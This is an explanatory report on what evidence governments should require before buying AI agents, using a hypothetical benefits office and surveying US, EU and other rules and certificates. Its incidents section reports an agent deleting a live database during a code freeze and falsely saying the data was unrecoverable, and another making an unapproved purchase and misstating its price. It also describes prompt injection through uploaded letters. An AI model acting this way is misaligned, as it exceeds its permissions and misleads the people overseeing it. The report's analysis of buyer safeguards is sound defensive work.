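# What evidence public procurement rules should demand before a government buys an autonomous AI agent

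## What does a government buy when it buys an AI agent, and why is it hard to judge beforehand?

Public procurement is the process by which governments buy goods, services and construction work from outside suppliers. It amounts to about 13% of GDP in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to the organization's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Some of that money now goes to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use tools to carry out a task over several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a system that reads a refund claim, checks it against the policy and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the policy is not.

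A hypothetical city benefits office handles 50,000 cases a year and wants an agent to answer claimants' questions, update their records and issue refunds of up to $500. Several vendors offer one, each with a polished demonstration and an impressive test score. The office has to decide what else to ask for before it signs a contract.

### The parts of an agent

The product has five parts. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Tools are functions the model can call. In the benefits office, these are a search of the case files, a form that edits a record and a payment interface. Permissions determine which calls are allowed, on whose account and up to what amount. Connected data is everything the agent reads while it works, including the benefit rules and the letters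 claimants upload.

Vendors describe their products in similar terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a model together with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. A system card is a developer's published document on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and limits.

A change to any of these parts can change what the agent does. The vendor may change the model but keep the product name. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, records that the available models vary as OpenAI retires older ones. Small changes to tools matter too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, proposes a test for this. The agent attempts a set of tasks, then repeats them after the testers reorder the fields a database returns, change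 a date format or rename a tool's parameters. Its score is the second success rate divided by the first, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The benefits office's record system has its own field names and date formats, and a vendor's published test will almost certainly have used different ones.

Connecting an agent to data also exposes it to prompt injection, in which the agent reads text hidden in a web page, email or file and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. For example, a claimant could upload a letter containing a line that orders a refund. Whether the refund goes through depends on the model, any filter in the scaffold, and whether the payment tool requires a second approval. Testing the model alone therefore tests only part of the product.

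An agent's permissions deserve the most attention from a buyer because they determine its action authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval. Instructions are a much weaker limit. A model told never to refund more than $500 could still attempt a larger refund, but a payment system that rejects refunds above that amount would block it.

### Three incidents

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with it when the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. SaaStr's account, *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, reports eleven warnings in capital letters. They had no effect because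 development work and live records shared one database, and the agent had full access to it. The agent's output then stated wrongly that the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin restored it by hand.

Within days, Replit announced separate development and live databases. According to Replit's *Development and production* documentation, the agent now cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over when the user publishes the app, though Replit flags possible data loss and waits for the user's approval.

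The second incident involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among its safeguards. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him to confirm (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, 2025). He had logged it in to grocery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. A card alert revealed the purchase within minutes, but Operator reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and said it was tightening the requirement.

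Operator no longer exists. OpenAI built its functions into ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent release notes*, 2025), and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now lists that product as unavailable too. OpenAI has since changed the safeguard for purchases so that approval no longer depends on the model producing a question at the right moment. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises to run a security check on every purchase and keep the card details from the agent. The payment network issues a token that stands in for the card only after the user approves the items, the total and the card, for instance with a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, 2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set, which would widen the agent's action authority again.

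New York City's chatbot for business owners could only answer questions, so it was not an agent. In March 2024 reporters found it wrongly telling businesses that they could legally take workers' tips and refuse cash, and telling landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept it online with stronger disclaimers, but the bot still answered yes when asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). In December 2025 the city's auditors were still getting different answers to identical questions, and even "NYC" and "nyc" produced different responses, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). The city's technology office claimed accuracy above 95%, but it had counted only recorded prompts.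 The auditors divided by all the questions users had asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The city had taken the bot down by February 4, 2026, after reportedly spending nearly $600,000 on its foundations (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

Rabanser and colleagues cite all three as systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. That is hard to confirm for New York because the technology office gave the auditors only a one-page summary of its 2023 testing. All three products ran on much weaker models than today's, so they are poor evidence of how often a 2026 agent would fail. The repairs are more instructive, because Replit and OpenAI both ended up restricting what the agent could do after instructions and training had failed to restrain it.

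### Advising and acting

When a system advises, a person can check its output before acting on it, as a caseworker can when correcting a draft letter. This protection depends on the person's ability to check, and a shop owner asking a city chatbot about the law has very little. When a system acts, any checking comes after the consequence. How much this matters depends on whether the buyer can reverse the action, how large the loss is and how soon someone notices. The eggs cost little and the card alert came quickly. The deleted database was a large loss that turned out to be recoverable. New York's chatbot gave bad advice for months before reporters exposed it, and nobody knows how many businesses followed it.

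In the benefits office the same agent would do things of very different grades:

| What the agent does | Can the office reverse it? | Size of loss | When would someone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply for a caseworker | Yes, before it goes out | Staff time | At once, if the caseworker reads it |
| Answers a claimant directly | Only by reaching the claimant again | Possibly a whole benefit, if the claimant misses a deadline | Perhaps never |
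| Changes a claimant's record | Yes, if a log keeps the old entry | A missed payment or letter | When the payment fails to arrive |
| Issues a refund | Partly, and slowly | Up to $500 each time | Quickly if too low; an overpaid claimant may not complain |

A small trial can easily miss a rare error that will occur many times once the agent is handling a full caseload. If an agent corrupts one record in every 1,000 cases, a trial of 100 cases would miss the fault about nine times in ten, but the agent would corrupt around 50 records in a year of 50,000 cases.

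### Where evidence can enter a purchase

A public purchase usually has six stages: requirements, market research, solicitation, evaluation of bids, award and contract management. *Your role as a procurement officer*, a guide from the nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership, lists the use case, evaluation criteria, pilots and contract terms among the things procurement staff decide or influence.

The office's best evidence at the requirements stage is its own past case files. They show which tasks are common, which are difficult and how often human staff get them wrong. Without the staff error rate, nobody can judge whether an agent's error rate is acceptable. At this stage the office also sets the agent's action authority, which is what the agent may do without a person. For example, it might let the agent correct a phone number but leave a change of bank account to a person.

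During market research, an office collects what vendors and their customers will volunteer, such as system cards, demonstrations, references from other cities and replies to a request for information. This costs little and commits nobody. The solicitation, the document that invites bids, can require test results in a set format, access to a trial version and acceptance of draft contract terms. An office that leaves out a requirement here will find it hard to add later, since new demands may mean reopening the competition.

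During evaluation, the office can run every bidder's agent on the same sample cases or commission someone else to do it. At award, the office and the vendor sign a contract that fixes the terms. These can include an acceptance test, with pass marks set in advance, that the product must pass before the office accepts or pays for it. The product is finished only after award, when the vendor connects its agent to the office's records and payment system. During contract management, the office can collect logs, complaints, incident reports and repeat test results for as long as the agent runs. The Open Contracting Partnership observes that the IT team or the buying department often does this monitoring, so the people who negotiated the monitoring rights may not be the ones who use them.

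Some purchases skip most of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) describes two such routes. In cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and other governments adopt its contract, so any testing covered another buyer's permissions and data. Governments also acquire AI features when they renew older technology contracts, and then there may be no competition in which to ask for tests.

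### What the vendor knows and the buyer does not

A vendor has seen its agent fail, in its own tests and at other customers' sites. It also knows which tasks it left out of the published results and which model it plans to switch to next. The benefits office sees only a demonstration and some documents. The OECD argues that a public body needs enough information about how a system works and what data trained it to maintain or monitor the system independently.

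Contracts currently do little to close the gap. The Federation of American Scientists analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one well-drafted clause can matter more than pages of boilerplate. But the analysis also found that agencies typically lack the capacity to assess algorithmic risk, and that some contracts run for a decade or more, which is longer than either Operator or its successor lasted.

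Even after buying an agent, a government may still be unable to see everything it does. According to OpenAI, the compliance logs for ChatGPT agent showed conversations involving agent tasks but not individual actions, such as the agent's use of its virtual computer. A benefits office with similar logs could read what a claimant asked for without seeing every step the agent took in response.

Public buyers have less freedom than private ones in how they evaluate an agent. European Union procurement law requires authorities to treat bidders equally and to tell the losers why they lost. US federal rules give losing bidders debriefings and a way to protest, and many states and cities have similar rules. The office therefore cannot give a favourite vendor a longer trial or a private hint about the test cases. It has to announce its criteria in advance, apply them to everyone and keep a record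 that supports its reasons. Vendors' own scores are awkward to use under these rules because results from different tests and scaffolds are not comparable. Agents also vary from run to run, so a losing bidder could fairly argue that a narrow win on a single trial may have been luck.

### Four safeguards

The office could rely on four kinds of protection, alone or together. The cheapest is a headline score, a single number meant to summarize how good a system is, usually its average task success on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Disaggregated results break that score down by task type, user group, repeated run, operating condition and severity of failure. A third-party test is designed and run by a body other than the vendor or the buyer.

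The fourth is a set of monitoring rights, which here means contractual rights to see logs, run tests, learn of changes or incidents, or suspend the system after the contract is awarded. These rights do little to help the office choose between bidders, but they still apply when the vendor replaces the model a year into the contract.

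## What do government rules already require vendors to show?

Government rules require a vendor to show very little before it wins a contract. Most of them instead require the buyer to take steps such as assessing risks or trying out the product, and let the buyer decide what the vendor must submit. The rules that do list documents ask for more detail about the AI model than about the agent built around it. None of the US, EU, UK, Canadian, Australian or Singaporean rules requires a vendor to submit a third-party test of how well its agent handles benefits cases.

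The rules also differ in how binding they are. The EU's AI Act is a law that binds both vendors and public bodies. The main US federal rules are White House memos, which bind federal agencies but apply to vendors only through solicitations and contracts. Much of the rest is advice that buyers don't have to follow.

### How US federal agencies must buy AI

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out how federal agencies should buy AI. This memo, M-25-22, is by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It applies to solicitations and contract renewals from the end of September 2025 onward. It still applied in July 2026, according to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

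M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An agency decides whether a product qualifies for that exclusion by considering whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. The memo therefore excludes an ordinary word processor that corrects spelling, but it probably covers one that people use mainly for its AI. It also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work for the agency.

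The rules would still cover an agent customized for benefits work. These exclusions might, however, exempt an agent feature included in an agency's ordinary office software, or an agent that an outside call centre adopts for its own convenience, even if the call centre's agent reads the same claimant letters.

M-25-22 sets duties for each stage of the purchases it covers. When an agency defines its requirements, it must bring together staff from several fields, list the likely risks and, as far as practicable, decide early whether the use is high-impact. High-impact AI is a federal category for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights, services, safety or critical assets. The decision comes early because the solicitation for a high-impact use must tell vendors which documents they must provide, including enough information for the agency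 to complete an impact assessment. An agency that recognizes a high-impact use only after award has lost much of its leverage to get those documents.

During market research, agencies should seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, including on networks like their own. For the benefits office, this would mean running the agent on a copy of its record system rather than on the vendor's sample data.

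The memo also strongly encourages performance-based requirements, in which the buyer states the result it needs and how it will measure that result, and vendors propose how to achieve it. For example, the office could require that the agent process a stated share of address changes correctly and never edit the wrong person's file. Vought cautions agencies to check that their measures match the outcome they want before tying payments to those measures. Paying a vendor for each closed case, for instance, would reward the vendor even when its agent closes cases wrongly.

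When agencies evaluate bids, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". They should also consider building a test environment on their own network. This duty to test before award is stronger than any in the UK or Australian guidance. But the memo sets no pass mark, number of cases or test method, and an agency with few technical staff can conclude that testing is not practicable.

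One of the memo's most useful rules is that an agency must use data it has defined itself when it evaluates a system independently. The data should resemble what the system will encounter in use, and the vendor should have no access to it, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can adjust its product to pass them. The rule appears among the terms for monitoring after award, but the same reasoning applies equally to bids.

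### Testing before a high-impact use

A companion memo from OMB, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), governs how agencies use AI after they have bought or built it. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it as a principal basis for deciding who gets critical federal benefits, who stays eligible or who is penalized. Human review of the output does not by itself change that. An official can decide that a particular use is not high-impact, but must put the decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

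M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Agencies often cannot inspect a vendor's code, model or data, so the memo allows them instead to query the service and observe the outputs, or to send the vendor evaluation data and receive the results.

These substitutes provide very different evidence. An agency that runs the queries sees every answer. If the vendor runs them, the vendor learns the test cases, and the agency sees only what the vendor sends back. M-25-21 encourages agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, which is hard to ensure once the vendor has that data. M-25-22 lets vendors do the testing in some cases, but the agency must then watch closely and require results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An agency that can run its own tests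 should do so and keep the test cases private.

Observing an agent's outputs has to include observing its actions, because an agent can send a claimant a polite and accurate reply while changing the wrong record. The benefits office would therefore need to read the conversation and inspect its test records and payment log after each case. Neither memo spells this out, because both cover AI in general and give no separate tests for agents.

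M-25-21 also requires an impact assessment before deployment. The agency must document:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now;
- the quality and suitability of the data and the model;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- when and how the agency will reassess the system;
- costs and expected savings;
- the findings of an independent reviewer;
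- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

To compare the system with current practice, an office might measure how often its human staff make mistakes, but the memo allows qualitative analysis instead. The independent reviewer must work inside the agency and must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer checks the agency's reasoning in the impact assessment but need not run any tests.

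Two exceptions weaken these duties. First, small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. This exemption is awkward for agents because a pilot may be the first time an agent handles real records and money. Second, the chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

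The Federation of American Scientists argues that M-25-21 leaves more to each agency than the Biden-era guidance it replaced, which makes consistent practice harder. One agency could require a vendor to run a long trial, while another accepts a few sample queries for the same product. The memo still gave agencies until April 2026 to document the required practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

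### The documents a language-model vendor must supply

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) has the most specific list of vendor documents. This memo, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order requiring that the large language models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. Almost all current agents rely on a language model, so the memo covers them too. It also covers models inside other software, so it could apply to an office product that M-25-22 does not cover.

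Every federal solicitation for a language model must request these items:

| Item | What the benefits office could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Whether the developer permits this kind of use |
| Model, system or data cards | How the developer trained and tested the model, and which risks it found |
| Resources for users | How to set up and operate the product |
| A way to send feedback | Where staff can report biased or untruthful output |

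None of these would show how often the agent pays the wrong claimant. The cards usually include benchmark scores, but Vought asks for scores on language-model benchmarks, which may not involve tools or records. Vought acknowledges in the memo that vendors rarely produce all three types of card.

An agency may request more if its planned use calls for it, such as the vendor's bias tests and methods, its benchmark scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and comparisons across languages. Of everything in the US rules, these items come closest to disaggregated results. Scores by language could matter a great deal to a benefits office, because an average might hide poor answers in Spanish. But the memo limits extra requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency that wants to know an agent's rate of wrong payments would do better to rely on M-25-22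 and M-25-21.

A company selling a benefits agent may build the scaffold itself but rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI. Vought notes that what a reseller can provide depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Information about what the seller has added, such as instructions and filters, is on the optional list. An agency could therefore meet the minimum with a thorough system card for the model and almost nothing about the scaffold.

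In M-26-04, Vought directs agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates that put the requirements into solicitations and contracts, though military departments may adapt the wording to the risk (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which runs many shared federal contracts, set October 19, 2026 as the start date for its own AI contract language (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

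### Rules triggered by decisions about people

The EU and Canada base their rules on the decision that a system makes or supports. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk if public authorities will use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. An agent that decides refunds could well be high-risk, while one that only corrects phone numbers probably would not be.

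The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, prepare technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The vendor must also give the buyer instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The fuller technical documentation is for regulators, so a buyer that wants to see it has to negotiate access.

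For benefits systems, the Act lets vendors assess their own compliance without an outside testing body. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must then monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it. A city that took a general-purpose agent and used it to decide benefits could also become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on the vendor's duties.

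The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for this group of systems until December 2027 at the latest. A buyer should confirm the current date before relying on the Act to make the vendor provide evidence.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. It must test for unintended bias before launch and, at the higher levels, have a qualified expert from a university, a company or another part of government review the system. The directive comes closer to requiring outside scrutiny than the US memos do. But the expert can do the review by only reading documents, and a bias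 test would not show whether an agent does its tasks correctly, such as editing the right file.

### Guidance written for agents

In May 2026, the US cyber-security agency CISA announced joint advice on agents with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is for vendors, developers and organizations that run agents. It is not binding, but it addresses agents' authority to act much more directly than the OMB memos do.

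The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and starting with limited autonomy. Its operators can then expand its access if continuing evaluation supports doing so. A person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agent Operator bought eggs without approval, which shows the danger of leaving that decision to the agent.

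One of the guide's hypothetical cases resembles that of the benefits office. An organization connects a customer-support agent to an outside scheduling component without reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent to reach account functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Testing whether the support agent answers customers correctly would not reveal this weakness. The buyer would also need to know what each component can access and whether the system checks permission at every request.

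The agencies recommend testing an agent with different tools, levels of autonomy and operating conditions, and deliberately attacking it. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Existing methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and they only partly capture real conditions. The agencies conclude that these limitations can make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible".

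Testing is still useful despite that conclusion. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a letter during a test, the office has a good reason to reject it. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because an attacker may find a hidden instruction that the testers did not try. This is a reason to limit what the agent can do even after it passes.

The guide's strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Benefit files contain sensitive personal information, so a literal reading would rule out most of what the office wants to buy. Australia's own Digital Transformation Agency (2026) was more optimistic a month later, describing agents that gather the information staff need to approve applications for services. A cautious office could reconcile the two by letting the agent collect documents and draft decisions while a person approves the changes and payments.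 It would then be buying much less autonomy than the vendor is probably offering.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recently published requirements for agents as an addendum to its technical standard for AI. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* says agencies "must" meet several criteria, but it also describes itself as best practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply", so its legal force is less clear than "must" suggests. IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency only "encouraged" agencies to use the underlying standard when it launched.

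The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements* are more useful to a buyer than the OMB memos' general duty to test. They include measuring how often each agent completes its task, whether it picks the right tool, and whether it passes accurate information to that tool. Agencies should also check that the agent stays within its access limits and retrieves the right information from memory. Suggested methods include comparing the agent's results with known correct answers and testing how it copes with hostile situations.

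The benefits office could use these measures to find out why an agent fails. Suppose the agent completes 90 of 100 test refunds correctly. Its overall score is 90% whatever caused the failures. If it chose the wrong tool in eight of them, the vendor may be able to fix the tool descriptions. If it chose the right tool but entered the wrong claimant number, the problem is more dangerous, because money would go to the wrong person.

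The addendum also suggests letting agents evaluate their own output, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording an agent's reasoning to explain its decisions. Both would produce weaker evidence. A record of the reasoning can help an investigator, but an agent's account of its own actions can be false, as it was with Replit's agent and Operator. The office should check that account against logs and records that the agent cannot alter.

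Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to the blog eGovAU, the authority describes agents as systems that take actions, adapt to new information and work with other systems to complete tasks for people. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, make people accountable for the agent and test it before deployment. These are sensible conditions for a purchase, but vendors do not have to submit proof of any of them.

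### Advice that relies on the buyer's questions

Other guidance covers AI purchases in general and lets buyers decide most of what evidence to require. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) are for central government, though other public bodies may follow them. They advise buyers to describe their problem instead of prescribing a solution, begin an impact assessment early and set points at which to stop or continue. Buyers can use a proof of concept or a competition between vendors to see how products perform, and should ask how bidders have dealt with bias in the data.

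The guidelines acknowledge that a buyer can learn little before award, because an AI system's effects may become clear only in deployment. They therefore advise buyers to plan for testing throughout the system's life. This remains good advice for agents, even though the guidelines were written for machine-learning systems, years before anyone was selling agents like these.

A newer UK notice, PPN 017, took effect in February 2025. It deals mainly with whether suppliers use AI to write their bids or deliver a service, and includes questions buyers can ask to find out. From the answers, a buyer could learn that an outsourced call centre plans to use an agent, but not whether the agent works.

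Australian federal buyers have more material. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) made AI impact assessments mandatory for federal agencies' use cases from December 2025, and each use case must have an accountable officer. It also published procurement guidance and a checklist. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* advises buyers to specify the testing method, its duration and the approval process in their requirements. For trial projects, the DTA's *Appendix 3* recommends requiring bias test results and measuring accuracy, fairness and user satisfaction. The DTA also offers model contract clauses, some of them optional.

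State buyers in Victoria follow separate guidance from Buying for Victoria, the state's procurement service, which tells them to complete an AI risk assessment and attach it to the procurement plan. It also says they should request technical information relevant to the intended use and consider asking for the supplier's internal AI policies. These policies can show that a company has a process for handling errors, but not how many errors its product makes.

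The Victorian guidance also warns that suppliers who use AI to write their offers can look more capable than they are. It recommends site visits, presentations and reference checks where a buyer has doubts. For an agent, a reference from another benefits office would be more informative than a presentation if that office gives its agent similar permissions.

### Comparing the rules

The table separates what the rules require from what they only recommend. "Not required" means the rules do not oblige anyone to provide that kind of evidence, though a buyer can still ask for it.

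| Rules | Vendor documents | Disaggregated results | Third-party tests | Buyer's own tests | Agents named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memos | Four items required for language models; more for high-impact uses | Optional | Not required; a reviewer inside the agency | Required for bids where practicable, and before high-impact use | No |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Instructions for use required, including accuracy | Required by group where appropriate | Not required for benefits systems | No general duty before award | No |
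| Canadian directive | No standard set for bids | Bias testing required, with no set format | Expert review at higher impact levels | Required before launch | No |
| Australia, federal | Advised | Success rates and tool use expected; bias results advised for trials | Not required | Expected | Yes |
| Victoria | Technical information and evidence of AI governance advised | Not required | Not required | Not required; risk assessment instead | No |
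| UK | Advised | Not required | Not required | Proof of concept advised | No |
| Singapore | Not required | Not required | Not required | Advised | Yes |
| Joint cyber-security guide | List of software components advised | Testing across conditions advised | Outside reviews of access advised | Advised | Yes |

The rules with the most legal force do not mention agents, but they still cover them because they define AI broadly. The rules that do mention agents are advisory or nearly so. An official who follows the binding rules to the letter may therefore never ask which tools an agent can call or how much money it can move.

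### Which rules would cover the benefits office?

The benefits office belongs to a city, so the OMB memos would not bind it. Neither would Canada's directive, which binds only federal departments, or Australia's federal rules. A UK council could choose to follow the central government's guidelines, and any office could use the Singaporean framework or the joint cyber-security guide. Only the EU's AI Act would directly bind a city and its vendor, and only for the parts of the agent's work that count as high-risk.

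In the EU, the vendor would have to state the agent's accuracy, but would normally have measured it on its own test cases. The office buying the agent would not know how it performs with the office's records, rules and permissions. The rules also don't require the vendor to test whether the agent gets the same case right every time.

If a US federal agency ran the same office, it would have to request the four documents and, where practicable, test the bids. It would also have to classify each of the agent's jobs. Deciding refunds is probably high-impact, because the agent's output would determine whether a claimant gets money. Changing a record could be high-impact if the change affects eligibility. Answering general questions probably isn't, unless claimants depend on the agent in order to apply. The cautious choice is to classify the whole agent by its most consequential job, since the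 same model and scaffold would do all three.

Even then, the federal rules would leave large gaps. The agency could run 100 cases once, find no serious error and proceed, although a trial that small can easily miss a rare fault. It would not have to repeat the cases, test the agent against prompt injection or report errors separately for claimants with limited English. No rule would set an error rate above which it must reject the agent.

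Australia's addendum would fill some of these gaps, because it covers tool use, access limits and hostile inputs. But it concerns how agencies design and run agents, so an agency could do all this work after choosing a vendor. It also sets no pass marks. In Victoria or the UK, the office might have a careful risk assessment and a vendor's policies but no measured error rate. Canada's expert review could expose a poor test plan, though the directive does not prescribe one suited to agents.

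The city can still borrow from all of these rules when it writes its solicitation. It could request the four federal documents, which vendors that sell to federal agencies should already have. It could keep its test cases secret, as M-25-22 requires for independent evaluations, and use the Australian list to decide what to measure. The city would have to write its own requirements for repeated runs, results by claimant group and a maximum rate of wrong payments.

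## How do private companies vet AI agents, and what can public buyers borrow?

Large companies mostly vet AI agents the way they vet other business software. They send the vendor a security questionnaire, ask for certificates, run a trial, and negotiate a contract that covers service levels, liability and insurance. A public buyer can copy most of these steps. But most certificates provide little evidence of how an agent behaves, and companies also rely on private bargaining that procurement law restricts.

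### How a company decides

In the questionnaire, the buyer asks where the vendor keeps customer data, who can read it and how soon the vendor reports a breach. For an agent, the buyer may also ask which model and tools the vendor uses. The buyer has only the vendor's word for these answers, so it also asks for supporting certificates. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, sets out a similar routine for people who audit AI products. The auditor looks for certificates such as SOC 2, reads the contracts and service levels, and examines testing records. Relying on an existing certificate saves work, but any mistake behind it carries over into the new review.

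If the paperwork is acceptable, the company may pay for a trial on its own data, often in a single department. The trial is the company's best chance to learn how well the agent works with its records and staff. The company can extend the trial, switch vendors or abandon the purchase, and it doesn't have to explain its decision to the vendors it rejects.

The buyer and vendor then negotiate service levels, which are measurable promises about the product. A vendor might promise that its software will be available 99.9% of the time and give the buyer a credit if it isn't. That promise doesn't protect the buyer from an agent's mistakes, because an agent could be online all month while paying the wrong people. The buyer has to negotiate separate limits on errors.

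The contract also settles who bears the losses. Vendors commonly cap their liability, for instance at a year's fees. If the benefits office paid $200,000 a year under such a cap and the agent caused $500,000 in losses, the office would bear at least $300,000. A buyer can ask for a higher cap or proof of insurance.

Large customers have more bargaining power. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *The model deprecation notice that landed during your code freeze* (2026) describes AI providers quietly postponing a model's retirement for their most important customers. A single city benefits office is unlikely to get the same extension.

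### What the certificates cover

A company may ask about three standards that apply to vendors, and a fourth applies to buyers:

| Standard | What it covers | Does anyone test the agent's behaviour? | How often? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's security and related controls | Not normally | Usually a yearly examination | Vendor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the vendor manages AI across its organization | Not as part of certification | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly checks | Vendor |
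| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | Yes | Quarterly, plus a yearly audit | Vendor |
| IEEE 3119 | How a buyer runs the purchase | Only if the buyer arranges it | Whenever the buyer chooses | Buyer |

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a vendor's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for US certified public accountants. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* describes two types of report. For Type 1, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed. For Type 2, the accountant also judges whether they worked in practice. The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy, but only security is compulsory.

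A Type 2 report could show that the vendor removes former employees' access and approves software changes before releasing them, which matters to an office handing over claimants' files. But the accountant doesn't normally give the agent a set of refund claims and count the errors. The closest criterion to such a test is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but vendors can leave it out of the report.

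Some examinations are also rushed. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes firms signing reports within days or weeks and warns that accepting unrealistic deadlines can cast doubt on an accountant's independence.

O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a proposed new version of the criteria until January 15, 2027. The accounting firm KPMG already lists AI risks such as model reliability among the things to consider in a SOC 2 examination. A buyer should therefore check whether a vendor's report covers the agent.

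ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures that organizations use to manage their AI. ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems, so a certificate has more outside oversight than a vendor's own policy document.

The certificate still covers the organization, not the agent. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, point out that such standards don't specify where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence it must keep to replay a disputed action. For example, a certified vendor might have a sound written policy that a person must approve every change of bank account, but the benefits office would still have to find out whether its record system enforces that policy or the agent is merely instructed to follow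 it.

IEEE 3119 is a standard that the engineering association IEEE publishes for government buyers. It is 177 pages long and costs $172, according to its catalogue entry (IEEE, 2025). It sets out steps for defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Following these steps could keep the office from forgetting something important, but the office would get an error rate only if it included a suitable test in its evaluation.

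### A certificate for agents

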